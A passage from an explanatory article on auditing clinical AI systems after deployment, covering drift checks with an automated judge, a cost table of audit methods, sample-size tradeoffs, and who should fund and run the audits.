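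After release, both the AI system and its judge can change, for example when a vendor updates the underlying model. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of cases that clinicians have labelled. Because the cases stay the same, any change in the scores means that the judge has changed. Clinicians should also audit fresh random cases, including some that the judge rejected, to test the system and to see how the judge handles new kinds of work, which the fixed set can't show.

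### What the audits cost and who should pay

At ten minutes per check, most of these methods would take one person a few weeks. The table compares the examples above, all for an error rate of about 5% in 10,000 outputs.

| Method | Human checks | Hours | Margin in percentage points | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of the 8,000 unreviewed outputs | 400 | 67 | About 1.2 | Reviewers were right about the other 2,000 |
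| Blind review of overrides and approvals | 600 | 100 | About 1.5 | Blind reviewers are right |
| Seeded errors and a recheck of overrides | 200 | 33 | About 1.5 | Seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones |
| Automated judge and a random human sample | 500 | 83 | About 1.6 | Reviewers of the sample are right |

Seeded errors take more work than the hours indicate, because the hours exclude the time needed to make them. They also depend on the condition that is hardest to verify. They are probably more useful for noticing that reviewers have become careless than for estimating the AI's error rate.

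Properly reviewing all 10,000 outputs would take about 1,670 hours, and the audits take between 2% and 6% of that. They are a much heavier burden for a team that has time to review only 2,000. If the next 400 outputs in line for targeted review have an error rate of about 10%, spending 67 hours on them would find about 40 errors, while a random audit of the same length would find about ten. By choosing the audit, the company would give up about 30 corrections to learn about the other 8,000 outputs. That is worthwhile if the result could change a decision, such as whether to withdraw the system. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many checks, so the company should decide how precise the answer needs to be before it starts. Abou Mrad and colleagues would require more evidence when a mistake could do more harm, reach more patients or take longer to reverse.

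Small organisations have to audit a larger share of their outputs, because the number of audits needed for a given precision depends only weakly on the number of outputs. A clinic with 800 unreviewed outputs would have to audit about 280 of them to get the precision that a larger organisation gets from auditing 400 out of 8,000. This is a good reason for vendors to pay for most audits and pool the results, since they profit from the system and can spread the cost across many customers.

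But a vendor also benefits from a low reported error rate, so it shouldn't choose the sample or the people who label it. The customers could do that jointly, or a regulator could, at the vendor's expense. Each hospital would still need a few audits of its own, since a pooled figure could hide a problem with its scanners, patients or accents. The hospital should pay staff for this work and schedule time for it. Otherwise it will fall to volunteers, like the radiologist mentioned earlier who monitored an AI system unpaid, and the audits will probably be the first thing dropped when the department gets busy.
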